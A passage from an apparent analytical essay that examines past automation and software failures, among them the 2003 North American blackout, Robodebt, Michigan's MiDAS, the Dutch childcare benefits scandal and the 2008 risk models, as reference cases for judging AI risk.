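| 4:13 | The collapse is complete |

A race condition like those in the Therac-25 stalled the alarm program while it was processing a single event, and new data piled up behind that event. The server running the program failed at 2:41. A backup server took over the program in its stalled state and failed 13 minutes later. Automatic messages alerted FirstEnergy's computer staff, who restarted the first server and believed they had solved the problem. They did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working. FirstEnergy also had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system itself.

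The first three lines disconnected because they came into contact with trees that FirstEnergy had let grow too tall. The Task Force found that the lines had not sagged unusually low. The software did not disconnect any line, and the rest of the control system kept collecting accurate data, though screens sometimes took up to 59 seconds to refresh. Operators could have found the lost lines by searching through many separate displays, but they took the absence of alarms to mean that nothing had changed.

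American Electric Power, a neighbouring company, noticed signs of trouble and called FirstEnergy at 2:32 and again at 3:19 about a shared line that had briefly disconnected and come back. FirstEnergy's operator replied that he had no alarm for it. Because the alarm had not sounded, American Electric Power's staff decided a minute after the second call to treat their own equipment's correct reading as a "fluke".

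The regional coordinator, MISO, might have warned FirstEnergy, but its computer model of the grid wasn't working for most of the afternoon. An analyst had switched off the model's automatic updates to fix a problem, then forgot to switch them back on and went to lunch. FirstEnergy's computer staff first heard about the problem with the alarms at 3:42, when an operator told them that nothing seemed to be updating.

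### Whether shedding load would have prevented it

The Task Force estimated from computer models that if FirstEnergy had cut off 500 MW of demand around Cleveland and Akron before 3:41, the load on the third line would have fallen only from 91% to 87% of its emergency limit. That line had already touched a tree several times and might have failed anyway.

The Sammis-Star line disconnected because the other losses had pushed its load to 120% of the limit while the voltage was low, not because of trees. Shedding 1,500 MW beforehand would have reduced the load to 101% and brought the voltage back above a safe minimum. The Task Force concluded that this could have averted the blackout. It would have meant cutting off about 12% of FirstEnergy's load to protect an area with 41 times that amount.

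It is less clear that FirstEnergy's operators would have shed load. The company had no automatic system for doing so when the voltage fell, and it could switch off few customers remotely. Its operators had no simulator training for emergencies. By about 3:45 the shift supervisor was telling his manager that they seemed to be losing the system, yet the operators shed no load in the remaining 20 minutes. Fear of blame may also discourage operators, since the Task Force recommended protecting those who shed load from liability and retaliation.

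The alarm failure made the blackout more likely, because with working alarms the operators would have learned of the first loss at 3:05 and had an hour to act instead of 20 minutes. The extra time might not have been enough to prevent the blackout, though properly trimming the trees probably would have prevented it.

FirstEnergy's alarm program controlled no lines or power plants. Its failure mattered because people relied on it to know when to act, so the harm it could allow depended on the power of the grid it monitored. This complicates a claim in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) that AI systems can do harm only through the power people put directly in their control. An AI system that only monitors other systems could also have a high damage potential if people relied on it in the same way.

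### How relays spread the collapse and helped to end it

A relay is a protective device that measures the current and voltage on a line and disconnects the line if the readings look like a short circuit. In a short circuit, the current is high and the voltage is low. A badly overloaded line can give similar readings, which is why the relay, working as designed, disconnected the Sammis-Star line although there was no short circuit.

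Some relays also detect faults well beyond their own line, as a backup in case other equipment fails. Within five minutes of the loss of the Sammis-Star line, relays with these settings disconnected another 13 important lines. The Task Force estimated that if the relays had not done so, each overloaded line might have lasted 20 to 30 minutes before sagging into something. That delay might have given people time to shed load. One smaller line had already lasted 20 minutes at more than 160% of its normal load. The relays protected individual parts of the grid in a way that put more strain on the rest, much as trading firms strained the market when they paused their programs during the flash crash.

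At 4:10:38 the Cleveland area lost its last major line to Pennsylvania. Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit still needed power, and the only major route left ran through New York and Ontario, around the far side of Lake Erie. The flow from Ontario into Michigan jumped from about 300 MW to 3,700 MW in roughly a second, too fast for any operator to respond. Relays treated the surge as a series of short circuits, and within seven seconds they had cut the Northeast off from the rest of the eastern grid.

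That separation also stopped the blackout from spreading further. The affected area accounted for about 10% of the eastern grid's load, and most of the grid to the south and west kept running. The disturbance weakened with distance, and the dense high-voltage networks around Pennsylvania absorbed more of it than the sparser ones in Michigan and Ohio.

The separated area had too little generation for its customers and broke into smaller islands, each of which had to balance its own supply and demand. As the frequency fell, automatic equipment disconnected customers using more than 10,600 MW in New York and 7,800 MW in Ontario. Utilities in the Northeast had adopted such equipment after a blackout in 1965. Most of New England and Canada's Maritime provinces reached a balance and kept their power, as did about half of western New York. Elsewhere, disconnecting customers was not enough, partly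 because many power plants had shut down to avoid damage. More than 508 generating units at 265 plants went offline.

The shutdowns kept the plants in good condition, so operators could use the plants to rebuild the grid. If the relays had tripped later, the blackout might have been smaller, but lasting damage to generators could have made it much longer for the people affected.

### The cost in money and lives

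Parts of the United States went without power for four days, and Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. The Task Force cites estimates of $4 billion to $10 billion for the cost in the United States. Canada lost 18.9 million hours of work, and its economic output fell by 0.7% that August. Even the $10 billion estimate, adjusted for inflation, is less than 2% of Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold.

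News accounts linked about 11 deaths to the blackout. Anderson and Bell (2012) compared deaths in New York City with the number expected from 1987 to 2005 records, allowing for weather and seasonal patterns. They estimated about 90 extra deaths in that city alone. Accidental deaths rose by 122% and deaths from disease by 25%, though the first figure is very uncertain, with a range of 28% to 287%. People aged 65 to 74 were the most vulnerable, according to the review *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*. Possible reasons include having to climb stairs when lifts stopped, slower ambulances and closed pharmacies.

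New York had about 8 million of the 50 million people in the affected area. If the death rate had risen as much everywhere as in New York, the blackout would have killed over 500 people, more than died in the two 737 MAX crashes combined. That estimate is probably too high, since some places kept their power and few had as many tall buildings. But people can easily underestimate the harm from an error when the deaths are spread across many hospitals and homes.

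### Normal accidents and their critics

In his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will inevitably have serious accidents, however carefully people run them. As Williams and Yampolskiy summarise the theory, the parts of these systems interact in complex ways that operators can't follow, and they are tightly coupled, so trouble in one part quickly affects the others. Perrow also argued that an organisation cannot fully give local staff the freedom they need to deal with surprises while keeping the central control that tight coupling requires.

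The blackout had both properties. At 2:02 p.m. a line in southern Ohio touched a tree and disconnected. Its loss had no significant effect on power flows around Cleveland, but MISO's model still treated the line as working and could not produce a valid result, which helped to prevent MISO from seeing the problems on FirstEnergy's grid. The surge around Lake Erie is an equally clear example of tight coupling.

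The main rival view, high reliability theory, draws on organisations that run dangerous systems for long periods without major accidents. Its supporters say these organisations put safety first, keep backups, train constantly and let local staff make decisions within a strong shared culture. The 2003 blackout also gives this view some support. Operators in New York, New England and the mid-Atlantic states had prepared for heavy demand that afternoon by keeping voltages higher and more equipment in reserve, which helped them absorb the swings. FirstEnergy had neglected routine work such as trimming trees and testing its alarms after repairs.

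Shrivastava and colleagues, whose work Williams and Yampolskiy also describe, argue that both theories can be right at different times. A careful organisation drifts into the normalisation of deviance that Barkett and colleagues saw at Boeing, until an emergency requires the discipline it has lost. FirstEnergy's alarms had failed before, and an employee told investigators that he was not surprised by the failure on 14 August. The company's tool for predicting what would happen if another line failed had been unreliable since 1995, and apparently nobody used it that afternoon.

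Perrow's theory explains how the blackout spread better than how it began. His claim that accidents are inevitable is hard to test because it sets no date by which one must happen. Shrivastava and colleagues call inevitability "immaterial for practical purposes" if the expected wait for an accident is longer than the system's life. The theory's account of coupling is more useful for judging AI. Williams and Yampolskiy expect AI components to cause more normal accidents by making systems harder to understand. A fast AI system could also leave people less time to intervene.

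### Spain and Portugal in 2025

At 12:33 p.m. on 28 April 2025, mainland Spain and Portugal lost almost all their power. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators, published an investigation by a panel of 49 experts. The panel blamed a combination of factors, including oscillations, gaps in voltage control and power plants that disconnected. The panel's summary does not list a software failure like FirstEnergy's.

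| | August 2003 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| People in the affected area | About 50 million | About 55 million |
| Load in the affected area | 61,800 MW | About 31,500 MW |
| Main electrical problem | Overloaded lines and low voltage | High voltage |
| Length of the final collapse | About seven minutes | About 90 seconds |
| Return of power | Up to four days in parts of the United States | Within about a day |

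The figures for load and the length of the collapse in 2025 come from the trade publication Digital Substation. Maturana and Blackburn (2026) reported for Euronews that the Iberian system could not control the high voltage. Power plants disconnect when the voltage goes too high, and their loss can raise it further, because lines that carry less power tend to push the voltage up. Shedding load also reduces the flow through the lines, so although it could have prevented the blackout in Ohio, it might have made the problem in Spain worse.

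TSCNET's *Expert Panel Final Report on 28 April 2025 Blackout* records that the disturbance affected only a small area of southwest France, and only briefly. Responsibility within Spain remains in dispute. The Spanish grid operator, Red Eléctrica, took part in the panel and denied any wrongdoing, according to PV Tech's *Combination of voltage and oscillation caused Iberian blackout, says ENTSO-E report*. Some people blamed Spain's dependence on renewable energy, but the government and some experts rejected that explanation.

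Officials reported eight deaths from the 2025 Iberian blackout. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, estimated 167 extra deaths in Spain on the day of the blackout and the next two days, with a plausible range of 28 to 300. They found no clear increase in Portugal, or in Spain over a full week, perhaps because some of those who died in Spain were so frail that they would have died within days anyway. García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage*, had earlier estimated 147 extra deaths over three days, but their range included zero.

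FirstEnergy's operators had an hour after losing the first major line before the cascade became unstoppable. Once power plants in Spain began to disconnect, people had only 90 seconds, which was too short to diagnose the problem and agree on a response. Only earlier preparation or automatic equipment could have contained the failure in Spain.

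## Automated benefit decisions that wrongly accused people

Robodebt, an automated Australian government scheme, unlawfully demanded money from about 433,000 people who had received welfare benefits. Between July 2015 and November 2019 it reached an average of 270 new people a day, while Knight Capital's router made that many trades in a fifth of a second. The government had more than four years to stop the scheme, compared with the 90 seconds people had to respond once power plants in Spain began to disconnect.

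### How averaging created false debts

The government wanted to recover benefits from people who had under-reported their earnings. Many Australian benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, and recipients had to report that amount. The tax office knew only what employers had paid over longer periods, often a whole year. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021), Robodebt combined the two kinds of record in four steps:

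1. The system took a person's income from the tax office's records and divided it evenly among the fortnights.
2. It compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight.
3. If the average was higher, it sent a letter asking the person to confirm or correct the figures.
4. If the person did not reply, or could not supply enough evidence, it treated the average as real income and demanded repayment of the benefits that such an income would have ruled out.

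Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights from July to December, then loses her job and claims benefits for the 13 fortnights from January to June. She correctly reports no income while on benefits. Averaging her A$26,000 over the Australian tax year, which starts in July, gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden A$13,000. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100 a fortnight, a simplified version of the real rules, she appears to owe A$450 for each fortnight on benefits, or A$5,850 in total, although she owes nothing.

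Averaging also understates her income from July to December, but she claimed no benefits in those months, so this does not offset the error against her.

Her situation was common. An expert report for the Royal Commission that later investigated the scheme, summarised by its author in The Conversation, found that the share of recipients with a stable income over a year ranged from under 3% to 10%, depending on the benefit. The method was therefore unreliable for at least nine recipients in ten.

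The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026) puts the unlawful debts at A$1.763 billion or more, about A$4,070 per person. The government collected A$751 million of this from 381,000 people, partly by reducing their later benefits and taking their tax refunds. When officials recalculated the debts from better evidence, they sometimes found that a person had been overpaid by at least as much as the government had collected. The original demands were still unlawful, because averaged income alone could not establish that anyone owed anything.

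### Five years of warnings

Government lawyers raised doubts before the scheme began. The dates below come from the two judgments and from the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), an investigation of six people involved.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Lawyers in the social services department warn that averaging may not fit the law |
| March 2015 | Cabinet approves the scheme from a proposal that does not mention averaging |
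| January 2017 | Officials pause the scheme after public criticism |
| April 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, finds the scheme lawful, and it resumes |
| By the end of May 2017 | A tribunal has rejected averaging in about 29 cases |
| September 2019 | The government's Solicitor-General advises that aspects of averaging are unlawful |
| November 2019 | The government stops raising debts from averages alone |

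The tribunal's rulings could have ended the scheme in 2017, but the government did not apply them to other people. It also did not appeal, though an appeal would have let a court settle the question for everyone. If each ruling concerned one person, the tribunal helped about one in 15,000 of those affected.

Other checks failed because officials misled the people carrying them out. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one official intentionally misled the social services department in 2015, while officials were preparing the proposal for Cabinet, and that another intentionally misled the Ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four people it investigated of corruption, including Scott Morrison, the minister for social services in 2015 and later prime minister. The Royal Commission had earlier found that Morrison allowed Cabinet to be misled because he did not ask why a legal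 warning had disappeared from the proposal. The National Anti-Corruption Commission referred nobody for prosecution because criminal courts could not use key admissions from its inquiry.

In its July 2023 report, the Royal Commission called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal" (quoted in barnoldlaw, 2023, *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings*). It also concluded that the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by the start of 2017. Permanently ending the scheme at the January 2017 pause would have spared roughly 280,000 people, assuming the debts were spread evenly over time.

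The government had already agreed in 2020 to cancel the debts and refund what it had collected, and it paid a further A$112 million under a 2021 settlement. Documents that emerged through the Royal Commission led to a second settlement, worth up to A$548.5 million, including A$475 million for compensation. The court approved it in June 2026. Most people who had paid money can choose a fixed A$1,750 or apply for an individual assessment. The court expects the last payments in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

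SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That matches the sum of the cancelled debts and the two settlements, but the government never collected about A$1 billion of those debts. Refunds and settlements alone cost about A$1.4 billion. The government had expected the wider package of welfare measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

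### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

Robodebt demanded repayment, but a computer system called MiDAS went further and found people guilty of fraud. Michigan's unemployment agency used it to decide fraud cases from October 2013 to August 2015. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC* describes how it worked.

When MiDAS found a discrepancy between a claim and an employer's records, it sent the claimant a questionnaire. Anyone who did not answer within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, received a finding of intentional fraud. So did anyone who chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also wrote that they had not meant to mislead. MiDAS could not judge intent, which is what separates fraud from a mistake. It then demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, and began seizing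 tax refunds and wages from people who did not pay. One claimant, Patti Jo Cahoo, faced a penalty of $28,380 on top of an alleged overpayment of $7,095.

The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reports that reviewers reversed 85% of the 40,195 findings that the computer had made alone and 44% of the 22,589 in which staff had taken part, or about 70% overall. The often-quoted error rate of 93% comes from an earlier review of 22,427 cases, reported in FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016).

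Most of the people whose MiDAS fraud findings the agency reversed had received too much in benefits, but they had not intended fraud.

The lower reversal rate for cases with staff involvement suggests that human review helped, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. Human review did not help much where staff followed the same bad rules. In 2017, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency reviewed a batch of staff-assisted cases from 2013 to 2015, and 72% of the reversals involved wages that the agency had averaged over a three-month quarter (*Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations*, 2017). Robodebt made the same mistake, but averaged income over a longer period.

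### All-or-nothing repayment in the Netherlands

The Dutch tax office wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud between 2004 and 2019. For part of that time, it used a risk-scoring model to choose which applications staff should examine, and the score depended partly on whether the applicant was Dutch. The model did not decide who had to repay, but an unfavourable score could expose a family to rules under which a small mistake had severe consequences.

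Parents sometimes had to repay all the childcare benefit they had received because of the smallest mistakes, according to DutchNews.nl's *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). If a family received €10,000 and made a mistake worth €100, a proportionate rule would reclaim €100. The all-or-nothing rule would reclaim €10,000, 100 times as much. A more accurate model would not have prevented this for families who really had made a small mistake.

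Redress has been slow and expensive. By February 2024 the government had taken over or cancelled €887 million of parents' debts, most of them connected with the scandal (NL Times' *Government takes on €887 million debts from parents with child benefit* (2024)). A year later, a committee warned that full redress could take 15 to 20 years (NL Times' *Benefits scandal compensation could take 20 years if gov't doesn't intervene* (2025)). The government now aims to compensate all the parents financially by the end of 2027, according to a letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the Dutch parliament.

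DutchNews.nl reported an estimate by the broadcaster NOS that the total may reach €14 billion. That would be about €200,000 for each of the more than 68,000 people who have come forward, though the total probably also covers administration and help for children and former partners.

In June 2026, unnamed sources told NL Times (2026) that about 20,000 parents had received compensation by mistake. Officials had assumed that the tax office's records of its letters were incomplete, so they believed parents who said they had not received one. After years of disbelieving parents, the government had no reliable way to tell which claims were valid.

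### British cases with faulty records

Britain's Post Office used accounting software called Horizon, supplied by Fujitsu, that sometimes showed shortfalls at branches where no money was missing. Between 1999 and 2015, prosecutors relied on Horizon's figures to convict more than 900 people who ran or worked in post offices. English law presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence otherwise, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of that evidence. The High Court ruled in 2019 that defects in Horizon had caused false shortfalls, and Parliament overturned most of the remaining convictions in 2024.

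A more recent British error ended much sooner. In 2025 the tax authority, HMRC, suspended child benefit for about 23,500 families because Home Office travel data suggested they had left the country for good. The data often missed people's return. For example, someone who flew out of Belfast and came home through Dublin could cross the land border into Northern Ireland without passing any passport control. HMRC had dropped a check against payroll records that would have shown that many parents were still working in the United Kingdom.

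Families had to prove they had never left. But within weeks of the first press reports, HMRC apologised, began to review the cases and restored the payroll check. HMRC already held records that could clear many of the families, so it had less excuse for the error and could correct it more easily.

### Why correction took years

Most of the people accused had to prove their innocence with poor evidence. Robodebt covered income as far back as 2010, and people often struggled to get old payslips from former employers. According to Kohl's *Automated Stategraft*, a finding in Michigan became final after 30 days even if the claimant had never received it, and the agency sent many findings to out-of-date addresses. Treating silence as guilt also makes mistakes hard to detect, because the record is the same whether the letter never arrived or a fraudster didn't answer it.

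The victims were numerous but isolated, and A$4,070 is a lot of money to someone on benefits but far too little to pay for a lawsuit. The Federal Court of Australia doubted that anyone could have brought the Robodebt case without a law firm that agreed to be paid only if it won. In Michigan, one group of victims won $20 million for about 3,000 people after almost nine years (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). But in another Michigan case, a court refused to let Cahoo and others sue on behalf of everyone affected, and an appeals court then ruled that the last two agency supervisors in the case were immune (FindLaw's *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*).

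The agencies also gained from the error, at least at first. Michigan's fund for penalties and interest grew from $3 million to more than $69 million in about a year, Kohl writes. Knight Capital's mistake appeared as a loss in its own accounts, so the firm had every reason to stop its router. In a benefits agency, false debts look like caught fraud, so a system appears to work better when it produces more of them.

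Alan Tudge was the minister in charge of Robodebt's department when the scheme drew criticism in early 2017. The Royal Commission found that he had used benefit recipients' information in the media to discourage complaints, and called this an abuse of power. It must have made other recipients more reluctant to speak publicly.

### Harms that refunds did not reverse

By the time of the 2021 settlement, the Australian government had refunded A$707.9 million, or 94% of what it had collected through Robodebt. The money was almost as recoverable as Bithumb's mistaken bitcoin payments, but the correction took much longer. Bithumb froze the accounts within 35 minutes, while people went without their money for years before Robodebt's refunds came.

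The Federal Court of Australia noted many documented deaths connected with Robodebt demands, and SBS News reported that some were suicides. The 2026 settlement includes compensation for people who developed a psychiatric illness after such a death. In Michigan, people lost homes and went bankrupt, and Carr found that some were still failing credit checks years later. Dutch social workers removed more than 1,600 children of affected parents from their homes. Some of the people convicted because of Horizon went to prison, and several died before courts cleared their names.

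How quickly someone stops the error matters for these harms, even if every payment is eventually returned. A refund after a month may prevent an eviction that a refund after four years would come too late to stop.

### How much was software and how much was policy

| Case | People affected | What the software did |
|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, 2015–2019 | About 433,000 | Applied an unlawful rule as officials had designed it |
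| MiDAS, 2013–2015 | About 50,000 accused of fraud | Treated silence and certain answers as proof of intent, as the agency had specified |
| Dutch childcare benefits, 2004–2019 | Tens of thousands of parents | Selected applications for examination |
| Horizon, 1999–2015 | More than 900 convicted | Recorded shortfalls that did not exist |
| UK child benefit, 2025 | About 23,500 families | Matched claims against incomplete travel data |

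Of these cases, only Horizon had ordinary software defects as its main technical problem. Robodebt and MiDAS worked largely as their owners intended. According to Kohl, the company that built MiDAS made the same point about its system, and the court record supports this, since the agency wrote the rules. A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review the system's recommendations, but the agency let MiDAS issue findings without review. The same firm had also recommended spreading earnings over time, so not all of the policy mistakes came from officials.

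Automation still mattered because it removed the labour that had limited the harm from bad rules. MiDAS decided more fraud cases in two years than the agency had handled in either of the two previous decades. A clerk examining each case might also have noticed that a person could not have earned half of December's wages in March, when they had no job.

However, unlawful rules can be applied widely without a scheme like Robodebt. In July 2025 an Australian court ruling meant the government had to recalculate more than A$4 billion of welfare debts, some decades old (University of Sydney's *The ghost of Robodebt* (2025)). The fault was income apportionment, another unlawful way of assigning earnings to fortnights, which the Ombudsman distinguishes from Robodebt's averaging (Anderson, in *Commonwealth Ombudsman public statement regarding OMI Income Apportionment Lawfulness*). Many of those debts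 may change little, so the A$4 billion overstates the money at stake, but the error lasted far longer than Robodebt.

It is also unclear how far Robodebt was an honest error. The judge who approved the 2021 settlement saw little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and called it a "stuff-up". Thousands of further documents then became public. The judge in 2026 wrote that the lack of a legal basis had certainly become clear by 2017, and called the scheme's continuation after that disreputable. Officials probably did not want to charge people who owed nothing, but at least some of them kept collecting debts they had good reason to think were false.

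### Who noticed and who could correct

Carlsmith's premise that people will notice and correct errors concerns existential harm, which none of these cases approached. But the premise should hold at least as well for smaller errors, and in Australia it failed for years. Recipients noticed the false debts soon after the letters arrived, and lawyers and tribunal members understood the cause. Nothing in Robodebt's software prevented anyone from switching it off, but the people who could have done so had budgets and reputations to protect, and they resisted correcting the errors.

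An AI system would not need its own goals to be protected in the same way. If its errors bring in money for its owner and harm people with little influence, the owner may defend it for as long as the errors are profitable. This outcome is not inevitable. In the UK child benefit case, HMRC gave way quickly once reporters had found the families and HMRC's own records supported them.

Robodebt's scale was limited, even though officials defended the scheme for years. Its unlawful debts were roughly 0.1% of Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold, and its 433,000 victims fall within Grey and Segerie's "local" level of harm. The scheme could claim back only benefits that people had already received, and one false debt did not trigger others. These limits came from the task the government gave the system, so they would have held however long officials defended it.

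## Whether the risk models of 2008 count as an automation error

The financial crisis of 2008 cost far more than Robodebt, the 2003 blackout or Knight Capital's faulty router. Salmon (2009) wrote in *Recipe for Disaster* that it had cost trillions of dollars, and he largely blamed a formula for estimating how likely loans are to default together. If he is right, an error in a computer model has already passed Carlsmith's trillion-dollar threshold. If the crisis does not count, the most expensive of these accidents is the blackout, which cost the United States at most about $10 billion. The crisis cost at least a hundred times more, so including it would dominate any forecast based on past cases.

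"Trillions" is a loose figure. The *Conclusions* of the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which the US Congress set up, also mention trillions, but for taxpayers' money committed to rescues, not money lost.

The 2008 crisis belongs with the other accidents if risk models gave wrong results that nobody intended, people acted on those results without checking them, and doing so caused most of the losses.

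### Cutting mortgages into tranches

A bank could pool thousands of mortgages and sell investors claims on the borrowers' payments. The claims came in layers called tranches, which absorbed losses in a fixed order. Suppose the pool is worth $100 million. The lowest tranche takes the first $10 million of losses and pays the most interest. The mezzanine tranche takes the next $20 million. The senior tranche loses nothing until losses pass $30 million.

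Credit rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's graded each tranche by its risk. AAA was the highest grade. BBB was much lower but still "investment grade", and many investment managers could not buy anything worse.

Banks then bought mezzanine tranches from many mortgage pools, put them into a new pool and cut that into tranches as well. The result was a kind of collateralised debt obligation (CDO), and a very large part of it could get an AAA rating even if everything in the pool was rated BBB.

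The senior tranche is safe only if the loans don't default together. MacKenzie and Spears (2013), in *‘The Formula That Killed Wall Street’*, illustrate this with a large pool in which each loan has a 2% chance of default. If defaults are almost independent, the pool's losses stay close to 2%. If they are very closely linked, the average loss is the same, but the pool usually loses almost nothing and occasionally loses nearly everything.

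### The formula for two loans

The Gaussian copula combines the default probabilities of separate loans into the probability that they default together. Oldrich Vasicek, a probability theorist, developed the first model of this kind in finance between 1987 and 1991. A decade later David Li, who built models for banks, added the copula function. He had learned about it from insurance mathematicians, who used it to price pensions for married couples because the death of one spouse makes the death of the other more likely.

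The model gives each loan a hidden score drawn from a bell curve. For a loan to a company, the score stands for the value of the company's assets. The loan defaults if its score falls below a threshold, which the modeller sets to match the loan's own default probability. The scores of different loans are correlated, since they all depend partly on the economy. For two loans:

P(both default) = Φ₂(Φ⁻¹(p₁), Φ⁻¹(p₂); ρ)

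- p₁ and p₂ are the default probabilities of the two loans.
- Φ⁻¹ turns each probability into a threshold on the bell curve. For 5% the threshold is −1.645.
- ρ is the correlation between the two scores, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical).
- Φ₂ is the probability that both scores fall below their thresholds.

If each loan has a 5% chance of default, the results are:

| Correlation | Chance that both loans default |
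|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.71% |
| 0.6 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 5% |

The first row is 5% of 5%. In the last row the loans always default together, so the chance is the same as for one loan. Between these extremes, the chance depends on how strongly the defaults are correlated, which nobody can observe directly.

### How a senior tranche came to look safe

For a large pool of similar loans, Vasicek found a formula for the probability that the share of loans in default exceeds any level x:

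P(share in default > x) = Φ[(Φ⁻¹(p) − √(1 − ρ) × Φ⁻¹(x)) / √ρ]

Here Φ is the probability that a single score falls below a given value. For the $100 million pool, we assume for simplicity that lenders recover nothing from a defaulted loan, so the senior tranche loses money only if more than 30% of the loans default.

| Default probability of each loan | Correlation | Chance that the senior tranche loses money |
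|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 1 in 7,000 |
| 5% | 0.3 | 1 in 72 |
| 5% | 0.6 | 1 in 22 |
| 10% | 0.3 | 1 in 16 |

An analyst who uses a correlation of 0.1 when the true value is 0.3 underestimates the senior tranche's risk almost a hundredfold. If the analyst also puts the default probability at 5% when it is 10%, the error is more than 400-fold. The lowest tranche is much less sensitive to these mistakes because losses are expected there in any case.

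Rating agencies made errors of both kinds when rating CDOs built from mortgage securities, according to *‘A device for being able to book P&L’* (MacKenzie and Spears, 2013). One group at an agency rated the mortgage securities, and another rated the CDO with almost the same method used for a pool of company debt. When Standard & Poor's introduced its rating software in November 2001, it set the correlation between mortgage securities of the same type at 0.3, the value it used for companies in the same industry. The agencies had little data on these correlations and relied largely on judgement. Their default records for subprime mortgages (loans to riskier borrowers) went back only to the 1990s and covered a period when house prices rose almost continuously.

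Correlation was an especially serious problem in the second round of pooling. A large mortgage pool averages out the bad luck of individual borrowers, such as illness or divorce, so the main risk left to its mezzanine tranche is one that all the pools share, such as a national fall in house prices. In Vasicek's model, if the pools are large and identical, their mezzanine tranches all fail at the same time. Suppose each tranche has a 5% chance of failing. With a correlation of 0.3 between them, the senior tranche of a CDO built from them would lose money 1 time in 72. If they all fail together, it would lose money 1 time in 20, as often as the tranches it contains, and the second round of pooling would give it no protection. Real pools differed from one another, so the actual risk was somewhere between these two figures.

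Four companies lost a total of $115 billion on CDOs of this kind, despite the securities' good ratings. Citigroup lost $34 billion, the insurer AIG $33 billion, Merrill Lynch $26 billion and UBS $22 billion.

### A coding error at Moody's

Even without a bug, the rating agencies' software could produce wrong ratings by calculating correctly from bad assumptions, much as Robodebt correctly applied an unlawful rule. Moody's did have a bug in another model, but its effects were much smaller.

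In 2006 Moody's began rating a new investment, the constant proportion debt obligation (CPDO). The issuer of a CPDO sold insurance against corporate defaults, with leverage that increased both gains and losses, and promised investors two percentage points above a benchmark interest rate. Moody's had no model for CPDOs, so it created one, and it gave the first CPDO its highest rating that September.

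In January 2007 an investment bank's model produced different results from Moody's model. A Moody's analyst looked into the difference and found a coding error that had raised Moody's results by 1.5 to 3.5 notches, or steps on the rating scale (SEC, 2010). The error affected 11 issuers and just under $1 billion of notes. The bank's independent calculation had exposed it within about four months of the first rating.

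Moody's corrected the code in February but left the published ratings unchanged. One member of the rating committee was inclined to keep the effect on ratings small rather than allow "the possibility of a hint that the model has a bug". In April the committee voted against downgrading the notes, partly to protect the company's reputation. Moody's began to downgrade them in January 2008, citing market conditions without mentioning the error. The public learned of the error from the Financial Times that May, 16 months after the analyst had found it. Moody's then dismissed three managers. The SEC did not bring a fraud case because it was unsure that it had jurisdiction over decisions made in Europe.

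In September Moody's disclosed an unrelated coding error in the model it used to monitor CPDOs. The agency put €854 million of notes under review and expected to lower their ratings by one or two notches, according to *CPDOs under review as Moody's announces further error*. By then the notes' ratings ranged from A3, which is investment grade, to B1, which is below it.

Both were software errors in the ordinary sense, and in the first case the organisation also resisted correction. But CPDOs insured company debt, so neither error explains the mortgage losses.

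### JPMorgan's spreadsheet

Value-at-risk is an estimate of how much a bank could lose over a short period in all but the worst cases. If a portfolio's one-day value-at-risk is $100 million at the 99% level, it should lose more than that on only one day in 100.

In 2012 JPMorgan lost $6 billion after a trader in its chief investment office built a huge position in credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on the risk of default. In its own investigation, the bank partly blamed a spreadsheet error that lowered the office's value-at-risk, according to Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013). To measure how much a rate had changed, the spreadsheet should have divided the change by the average of the old and new rates. Instead it divided by their sum, which is twice the average, so every measured change was half what it should have been. For example, a rise from 2% to 3% was measured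 as 20% instead of 40%.

People had chances to catch the error. CFO magazine reported that an internal group that reviewed the model called the spreadsheet calculation "error prone", but that the bank never upgraded its systems to automate the work. The employee who ran the model worked under the person who had created it.

The JPMorgan case is a clearer example of software error than the 2008 crisis because it involved a definite, apparently unintended mistake in a spreadsheet formula. The mistake made the position look less dangerous, but traders chose the position, so the error accounts for only part of the $6 billion loss.

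### The case for counting the crisis

The best argument for including 2008 is that investors relied on the rating models instead of their own judgment. MacKenzie once asked a senior figure at a firm that managed mortgage CDOs which correlation model the firm had used, and got a blank stare. The firm had no model of its own. MacKenzie and Spears write that market participants had in effect "outsourced" the analysis to the agencies. A bank could download Standard & Poor's software and check whether a planned CDO would get the ratings it wanted, without studying the mortgages.

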